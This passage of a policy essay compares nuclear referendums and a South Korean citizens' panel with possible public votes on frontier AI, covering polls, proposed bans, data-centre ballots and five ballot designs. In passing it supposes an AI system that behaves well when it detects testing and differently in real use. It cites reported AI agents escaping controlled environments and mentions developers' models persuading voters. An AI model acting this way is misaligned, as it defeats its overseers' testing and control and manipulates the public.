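Majone would expect popular decisions to be short-lived, and several were. Sweden repealed its phase-out after thirty years, Italy's parliament voted to revive nuclear power 22 years after the first referendum and again 15 years after the second, and Switzerland may drop its ban after nine. Austria's refusal has lasted since 1978, partly because of Chernobyl. But elected politicians have been even less consistent. Germany agreed on a phase-out in 2000, gave its reactors more time in the autumn of 2010, and began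 shutting them down in March 2011, all without a referendum. Thirty years is short for an industry that plans sixty years ahead, but it is long enough for most of the facts to change. A society that could not revise its view of acceptable risk would be worse off than one that sometimes revises it too often.

### Citizens who study first

A middle option between a mass vote and a panel of experts is to have a smaller number of ordinary citizens study the question before they answer it. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl proposed that perhaps a thousand people chosen by lot deliberate for a year, with experts to advise them, and then announce their conclusions. Sunstein also wants deliberation, because he thinks it can correct people's factual errors without changing their values.

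In the mid-1970s, the Swedish government paid for study circles on energy, and about 80,000 people took part. Many finished at least as uncertain as they had started, which disappointed officials who had hoped for a clear answer. Their uncertainty was reasonable, since specialists also disagreed about waste and accident rates.

South Korea used a method closer to Dahl's in 2017. President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but instead suspended construction and let a citizens' panel recommend what to do. The organisers selected the panel to resemble the population. Its members studied material from both sides, questioned specialists and held small-group discussions, ending with a three-day meeting. More than a third had been undecided at the start, but by the end 59.5% of the 471 participants wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% did not. Separately,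 53.2% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. The government accepted both recommendations.

The panel avoided several faults of the referendums. Turnout was not an issue, and participants had weeks to learn about the reactors and their alternatives. They also answered separate questions about two particular reactors and about further expansion, so they could support the reactors while opposing expansion. Many Swedes in 1980 may have wanted to express that combination more clearly.

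But 471 people cannot give consent on behalf of 50 million, and those who lived near the site had no special say. The organisers chose the material and the speakers, so they had the same kind of power as someone who writes a ballot question. A panel also gives losing campaigners less reason to accept the outcome than a national vote would, because most of them could not take part. One solution is for a panel to examine the question and publish its reasons before everyone votes. Oregon does this for some ballot measures, but no country has yet done it for a nuclear referendum.

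South Korea's answer on long-term policy did not last either. Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, campaigned against the phase-out and dropped it after taking office in 2022.

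## Could a referendum authorize frontier AI?

By early December 2026, no country had held a national vote on whether a company may develop or release a frontier AI system, but some campaigners had already called for public support to be a condition of developing superintelligence. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories, who range from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton to the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". FLI defines superintelligence as an AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive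 tasks (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

Much like Taiwan's 2025 question, the two conditions leave experts to judge safety and the public to decide whether it wants the technology. But the statement doesn't specify whose agreement counts or how to measure it. Taiwan's restart proposal won 74% of the vote but failed, while 50.5% was enough to keep Austria's finished reactor shut.

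### Proposals and local ballots

The most far-reaching national proposal would leave the decision to Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced systems until a new federal department had rules and a review process. According to Landes (2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*), the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, above that threshold. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.

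The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could veto a new version.

Switzerland could hold a binding national vote on AI sooner than most countries. Campaigners there have proposed a popular initiative, called the Internet Initiative, that would require AI providers to assess the risks of their systems. That requirement alone would still let companies decide whether to release them.

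The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, tried to ban superintelligence locally. In June it asked for a national moratorium in its resolution *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 4 November it voted 7–0 to prohibit anyone from distributing or deploying superintelligence in the city. The ordinance's author, Dave Rollo, conceded in Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) that the city could not yet enforce it, but he hoped that hundreds of cities would pass similar bans and force state and federal lawmakers to act. The mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced a veto on 19 November. She was concerned that the city might have to monitor private digital activity to find violations, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026).

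Rollo's original draft would have required a referendum to lift the ban, with the consent of 95% of eligible voters. Indiana Public Media reports that the council removed this clause. RedState's opinion article *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026) describes the clause as part of the ordinance that passed, but may have relied on the earlier text. Any electorate would be unlikely to meet this threshold. The highest turnout in any of the national nuclear referendums was 75.6%, in Sweden, so even a unanimous vote would have fallen short.

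On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on the data centres that house AI systems. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects (Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026). The lower success rate that first circulated, about 33 restrictions passed out of some 45 measures, came from an early count in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, when several results were still missing.

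The measures varied. Many applied only to data centres that would draw more than 25 megawatts, and some lasted only for a set time, such as 180 days. A Kansas measure banned the heaviest water users for ten years, a ban that only another public vote could reverse, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Others let residents vote on individual projects, much as the Swiss initiative of 1979 would have done for reactors. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a measure requiring officials to ask voters before offering tax incentives for another data centre. Common Dreams' *Small Wisconsin City Overwhelmingly Passes First-of-Its-Kind Measure Restricting AI Data Centers* (2026) describes this as a veto for residents. A November initiative in Janesville, also in Wisconsin, would require voters' approval for a proposed $8 billion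 centre, according to Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative requiring approval* (2026).

Most of these votes were not about whether AI is dangerous. In Ohio, which had the most measures, voters talked about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Someone who uses a chatbot every day can vote against a data center near her home, just as residents of Karlshamn could support nuclear power for Sweden but refuse a reactor nearby.

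Local limits haven't done much to slow AI either. More than 300 local bans across the United States had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while Tom's Hardware expected 38 gigawatts to come into service by 2027. Most Ohio projects with permits will go ahead. Limits on new construction may even help companies that already have data centres. National Law Review expects existing centres to face less competition and command higher rents.

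### What the polls measure

Polls suggest that a ban on superintelligence would start a referendum campaign with a large lead. When the firm Data for Progress described the Sanders–Casar bill to more than 1,300 likely voters in September, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. Even among Republicans, 63% supported it.

But the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, and people may have wanted only one of them. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported in 2025 that 30% of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be developed, less than half the 68% who supported the bill. Opinion may have changed, but it seems at least as likely that many of the 68% mainly wanted the pause. A ballot could separate the two proposals, as the Swiss did in 1990 with the moratorium and the phase-out.

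FLI's own poll, which Hardin summarises, found that 64% did not want superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported current unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone who had not chosen the status quo as an opponent of the race, including people with no opinion. The claim that 97% of Swedes voted for a phase-out in 1980 has a similar weakness.

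The choice of alternatives can change the result. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey in which 57% of voters supported banning local data centres, but only 38% did when they could choose standards instead. About a third of the apparent support for a ban therefore came from people who preferred something milder. The survey also found that voters preferred required safeguards for AI to either a ban or no regulation. The institute and FLI both want stricter rules, and Data for Progress works for progressive causes, so their polls deserve some caution, although this finding would not help a campaign for a ban.

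Defining what to ban is also difficult. Bloomington's ordinance covers AI that can vastly outperform any human and improve itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, is much broader. According to its official summary, it covers any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, thinks such technology may already exist, and compares Bloomington's ban to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong". Two people voting to ban superintelligence could disagree about whether the ban covered a product already on their phones, whereas voters in 1978 knew which building Zwentendorf was.

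### Who can stop a release now

In the United States, the company that builds a frontier model decides whether to release it. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* explains. The European Union requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but the company does not need a licence before release. China requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, though officials look mainly at the content it might produce.

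A nuclear referendum took a decision away from a parliament or a regulator. In the United States, a vote on frontier AI would take the decision mainly from company executives, which changes the argument about who should decide. Majone gives two reasons for trusting independent agencies: they can be consistent over time, and they have to explain themselves. These give little reason to trust an executive who is competing with other companies and owes the public no explanation.

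The size of the possible harm also strengthens the case for consent. Evan Hubinger, who leads AI safety research at Anthropic, considers the risk from present models low, but he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams. He may be quite wrong, but no regulator would license a reactor whose own engineers gave such an estimate, while AI companies need nobody's permission to continue. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complains that none of them has asked humanity whether it agrees.

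Supporters of a vote can also point out that Congress has passed little on AI safety, while over half of the data-centre measures began with citizens collecting signatures. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The group has an interest in a dramatic figure, but the companies lost almost everywhere, so their spending evidently did not decide the results. The result of a popular vote can also outlast the government that called it, as Austrian politicians found when they wanted to open Zwentendorf.

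A ban would also harm people, some of whom would never know it. If a powerful system could have found a cure for a disease five years earlier, the people who died of that disease in those five years would be victims of the delay, much as people downwind of a coal plant can be victims of a decision against a reactor. FLI responds that narrower AI tools can do most of the medical work without the danger. Nobody knows whether that is true, so people voting on superintelligence would in effect be guessing.

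The US Constitution provides no way to hold a national referendum, but many states let citizens put a law on the ballot. California is one of them, and because several of the leading developers are based there, a California vote could have more effect than a national vote in most countries. Congress could override the resulting law, and an industry-backed political committee has been spending heavily to promote a single federal standard that would displace state rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

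### A no needs less expertise than a yes

Voters in nuclear referendums usually decided before the regulator had finished its work, but those who voted yes could often expect a further review. If the Swiss vote in February to lift their ban on new reactors, ENSI, the nuclear regulator, will still have to examine any proposed reactor three times. If Americans voted yes to a frontier model in 2026, no public body would then have to find it safe, so they would be authorizing whatever level of danger the company considered acceptable.

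A no vote does not depend on a later review the way a yes vote does. People can refuse a technology because they don't know enough about its dangers, and the refusal takes effect without anyone measuring those dangers. So the lack of a licensing regulator is a much more serious objection to a referendum that would authorize frontier AI than to one that would stop it.

Supporters reply that the vote could come before the regulator exists and lead to its creation. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, for example, the pause would last until the new department could review models, so developers who wanted to resume would have a strong reason to help set it up. But creating an agency by law is easier than staffing it. Italy's nuclear agency still had hardly any staff almost two years after parliament created it. An AI regulator would have to recruit many of its specialists from the companies it supervised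 and would depend on those companies for much of its evidence. If it took five years to become competent, the pause would last much longer than voters had agreed to.

### A danger without a failure rate

Engineers could estimate the probability of a reactor accident from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. A frontier model has no such parts. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and the harm it can do depends on who uses it, for what purpose, and which other systems it can access. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, but they have no accepted way to turn the results into a yearly probability of disaster.

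Estimates like Hubinger's are expert opinion, as was the Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 figure. People voting on AI would not have even a disputed calculation like Rasmussen's.

RedState's article describes the Bloomington ordinance as requiring scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe to 99.9999% certainty before anyone can lift the ban. Suppose this means that the chance of a disaster must be below one in a million per use. If testers ran the system n times without a failure, they could rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence only when

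(1 − 1/1,000,000)^n ≤ 0.05, which requires n ≈ 3 million.

They could perhaps run three million tests on a computer, but the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent of each other. A system that can tell when it is being tested may behave well in all three million tests and then behave differently in real use. And if the ordinance meant a one-in-a-million chance over the technology's whole life, no number of small-scale tests could establish that.

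People make many decisions without knowing the probabilities, and supporters of a vote are right that voters managed to do so in 1978. Shrader-Frechette argues that when nobody knows the odds, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to impose the risk. That supports voting no until there is better evidence, but it gives voters no way to tell when the evidence is good enough to vote yes.

Another problem arises if voters judge one model at a time. Suppose each new model adds a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, which a majority thinks worth accepting for the benefits. After 20 models the total chance is

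1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

The same majority might have rejected a 9.5% risk if asked about it at the start. Sweden's ballot at least set a maximum of twelve reactors, so voters could consider the whole programme.

### Borders, copies and the last chance to say no

Radioactivity from Chernobyl crossed borders, but it did the most damage near the plant. The risk from a frontier model isn't concentrated around one site, because people around the world can use it on the day of release, and a system that escaped human control or helped someone make a biological weapon could harm people anywhere. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US referendum would exclude nearly everyone at risk.

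Supporters can answer that the present arrangement leaves out even more people. They could also argue that a vote would help a government negotiate. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a negotiator whose own public limits what he can concede can sometimes get better terms. A US president who could not lawfully permit superintelligence at home would have a strong reason to seek the worldwide ban that the Sanders–Casar bill calls for. But China's leaders might conclude that their main competitor had withdrawn, and speed up. The Trump administration, which treats AI as a contest with China, would expect this. Nuclear referendums offer little guidance, because Austria left a reactor idle without losing a contest with its neighbours or making their reactors more dangerous.

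A decision to release a model is also harder to reverse than a decision to build a power plant. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. But if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and no later vote can recall every copy.

The right time for a vote may be even before release. Austria could let the owners of the Zwentendorf plant finish building it and still avoid all the nuclear danger, because an unfuelled reactor cannot melt down. A trained model can do harm as soon as its developers let it act, even inside the company. ExecutiveGov reports that in September 2026, ten members of the House of Representatives cited incidents in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments. A vote on release would come too late to prevent such an accident.

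A vote before training would be early enough, but voters would know very little about the model. Developers can roughly predict how well a larger model will perform on average, but not which dangerous abilities it will have. The Swiss framework licence involves a similar trade-off, since citizens vote before anyone has submitted a detailed design. A nuclear regulator can still catch a bad design before any fuel is loaded, whereas an AI regulator would have to be present during training and internal use.

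### When the subject of the vote can campaign

Experiments have shown that a conversation with an AI system can shift people's political views. The companies with the most to gain from a yes vote own such systems and could use them to campaign in a great many conversations at once.

Small effects can matter in a close vote. The yes side in Austria would have won if 14,735 no voters had switched. An AI campaign that had spoken with a tenth of those who voted, about 318,000 people, would have needed to change about one in 22 of their votes to reverse the result.

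That example assumes people would agree to talk and would still hold their new view on voting day. Study participants have agreed to take part, while most voters ignore campaign messages. Opponents of AI can also use it, and some may be willing to. The data-centre results suggest people are hard to persuade when the question concerns their own electricity bill, but they may be easier to persuade about something remote and unfamiliar. Even without AI, support in Switzerland for fixed reactor closing dates fell by 11 points in the last weeks of the 2016 campaign.

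Leaving the decision to parliament would not remove the problem, because a company that can persuade a million voters can also try to persuade a few hundred legislators, and may find it easier. Electoral law could require campaigns to disclose when a message comes from an AI and whose instructions the AI follows, and could bar a developer from using its models to campaign in a vote about them. Open-weight models would make that ban hard to enforce, because outsiders could run copies without the developer's involvement. A developer might also influence voters without campaigning, if millions of them asked its chatbot how to vote. Voters would need independent tests of how the most popular systems answered that question.

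### Thirty-six weeks

The Swiss parliament approved the law to lift the reactor ban on 18 June 2026, and citizens will vote on it about 36 weeks later, on 28 February 2027. If the leading AI model typically stays ahead for seven weeks before a competitor overtakes it, the lead would change about five times in that period. A referendum on the most capable AI model, held on the same timetable, would therefore be a vote on a model that several competitors had already overtaken.

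A faster procedure would help only partly. Austria took 130 days from the bill to the vote in 1978, which is still long enough for two or three changes. Citizens' proposals can take much longer. The "Stop the Blackout" initiative reached the Swiss authorities in February 2024 and had not gone to a vote nearly three years later.

However, in the example, companies can release models whenever they like. If no comparable model could be released without a vote, the leading model would stay in front until voters approved the next one. Switzerland has up to four national voting days a year, so it could approve at most four sets of models a year, whereas the lead would change about seven times a year at the assumed pace. Many supporters of a vote would welcome the slower pace. The mismatch between votes and releases matters most when only one country votes, because its citizens would be considering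 models that people elsewhere had already replaced.

Voting on a class of systems avoids the need to name a model. The Sanders–Casar pause, for example, covers anything trained with more than 10^25 operations, whoever builds it. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the amount they need falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a system trained with 10^25 operations would be as capable as one that needed 9 × 10^25 at the time of the vote. Developers could then stay just below the legal limit and still build something that voters thought they were stopping.

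A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to stay just under it. The common limit in the data-centre measures was 25 megawatts, and OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone would also have to update a computing limit as methods improved. The delays would return if voters did this, and if a regulator did it, voters would first need to decide what the limit was for.

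Voters could set a limit on the risk itself. Such a limit would remain valid when the technology changed, because it would be defined by harm rather than computation. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal of this kind, that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Commissioners chose that figure, and no national nuclear referendum has asked voters to set one.

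Suppose voters allowed a one in a million chance per year that AI would kill everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that averages 8,000 deaths a year, though in almost every year there would be none. Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade is roughly 1% a year, about 10,000 times the limit. A developer who believed him would have to stop, while one who put the risk at one in ten million could continue. Until researchers agree on how to estimate the risk, such a limit would leave the decision to whoever made the estimate.

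### Five possible ballots

| Ballot | What voters would decide | What it would need first | How long the answer could last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | Whether a company may release a named system | A finished safety review, frequent voting days and a rule that holds back comparable models | Weeks or months |
| Moratorium | Whether to stop a class of systems for a time | A definition that inspectors can apply, monitoring of large data centres and a rule for ending it | Until it expires, if someone updates the definition |
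| Risk limit | How much danger to tolerate | A regulator that can refuse a system, and an accepted way to estimate the danger | Many years |
| Conditional question | Whether to allow a class of systems if a regulator finds it safe | A regulator, and a legal meaning of "safe" that voters can read beforehand | Until the expected benefits or the alternatives change much |
| Citizens' assembly, then a vote | Any of the questions above, after a panel has published its reasons | Independent organisers, evidence from several sides and a few months | As long as the answer to the question chosen |

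Of the five designs, voting on each model would most resemble a patient's consent before an operation, but it is the least practical. Turnout in Swiss nuclear votes was often below half even though the votes were years apart. Few people would study a safety report every few months, and companies would soon learn which voting days had the lowest turnout. This design might work for a rare decision, such as one about the first system that a regulator had classed as able to escape human control.

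A country could vote on a moratorium now. It would not need a safety finding, and training the largest models takes so many specialised chips that inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a violation. Deciding how the moratorium should end is harder. Switzerland's nuclear moratorium of 1990 expired after ten years unless voters renewed it, so anyone who wanted to continue it had to win again. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep a ban until scientists and the public agree to lift it. The second rule is safer if the danger is as large as Hubinger believes, but if the danger is much smaller, people could lose decades of benefits because nobody organised a majority to lift the ban. A two-year moratorium with a vote on renewal would be a fair compromise, though developers would have a chance every two years to persuade voters that the danger had passed.

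In a referendum on a risk limit, voters would decide how much risk is acceptable, a question on which engineers have no special authority. Most voters have never had to make that judgement. Almost nobody has a settled opinion on whether a risk of one in a million or one in 100,000 is too high, and the answer would probably depend on which figure the ballot printed. Until researchers can credibly estimate the risk, voters could set a limit on something that inspectors can observe. For instance, they could prohibit companies from releasing any model that independent testers have used to produce working instructions for a biological weapon. Such a rule would cover only the dangers that somebody had thought to test for.

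The conditional question is easier to understand, and it protects voters who want the technology only if it is safe. Taiwan's 2025 version left the regulator to decide what "no safety concerns" meant. An AI version written today would be worse, because no law or established practice defines such words for AI. A parliament would first have to pass a safety standard, name the authority that applies it and make the authority's reports public. Voters would then know what they were agreeing to, and a yes vote would take effect only for systems that met the standard. Of the five designs, this one comes closest to letting a referendum authorize frontier AI without asking voters to judge its safety themselves.

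An assembly like South Korea's panel on nuclear power could improve any of these votes by deciding which alternatives go on the ballot. This matters because a third of those who support a ban prefer standards when offered the choice. The assembly would have to hear from people who do not work for AI companies, which is difficult because these companies employ many of the leading specialists and control access to the models.

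An assembly could also include people from other countries, which a national referendum cannot. In 2021 a Global Assembly brought together 100 people, chosen by lot from around the world, to discuss climate change before the United Nations summit in Glasgow. It had no power over any government. But if members of a similar assembly on frontier AI questioned developers and published their own views and reasons, American or Swiss voters would at least know what some of the other people at risk thought before deciding for them.
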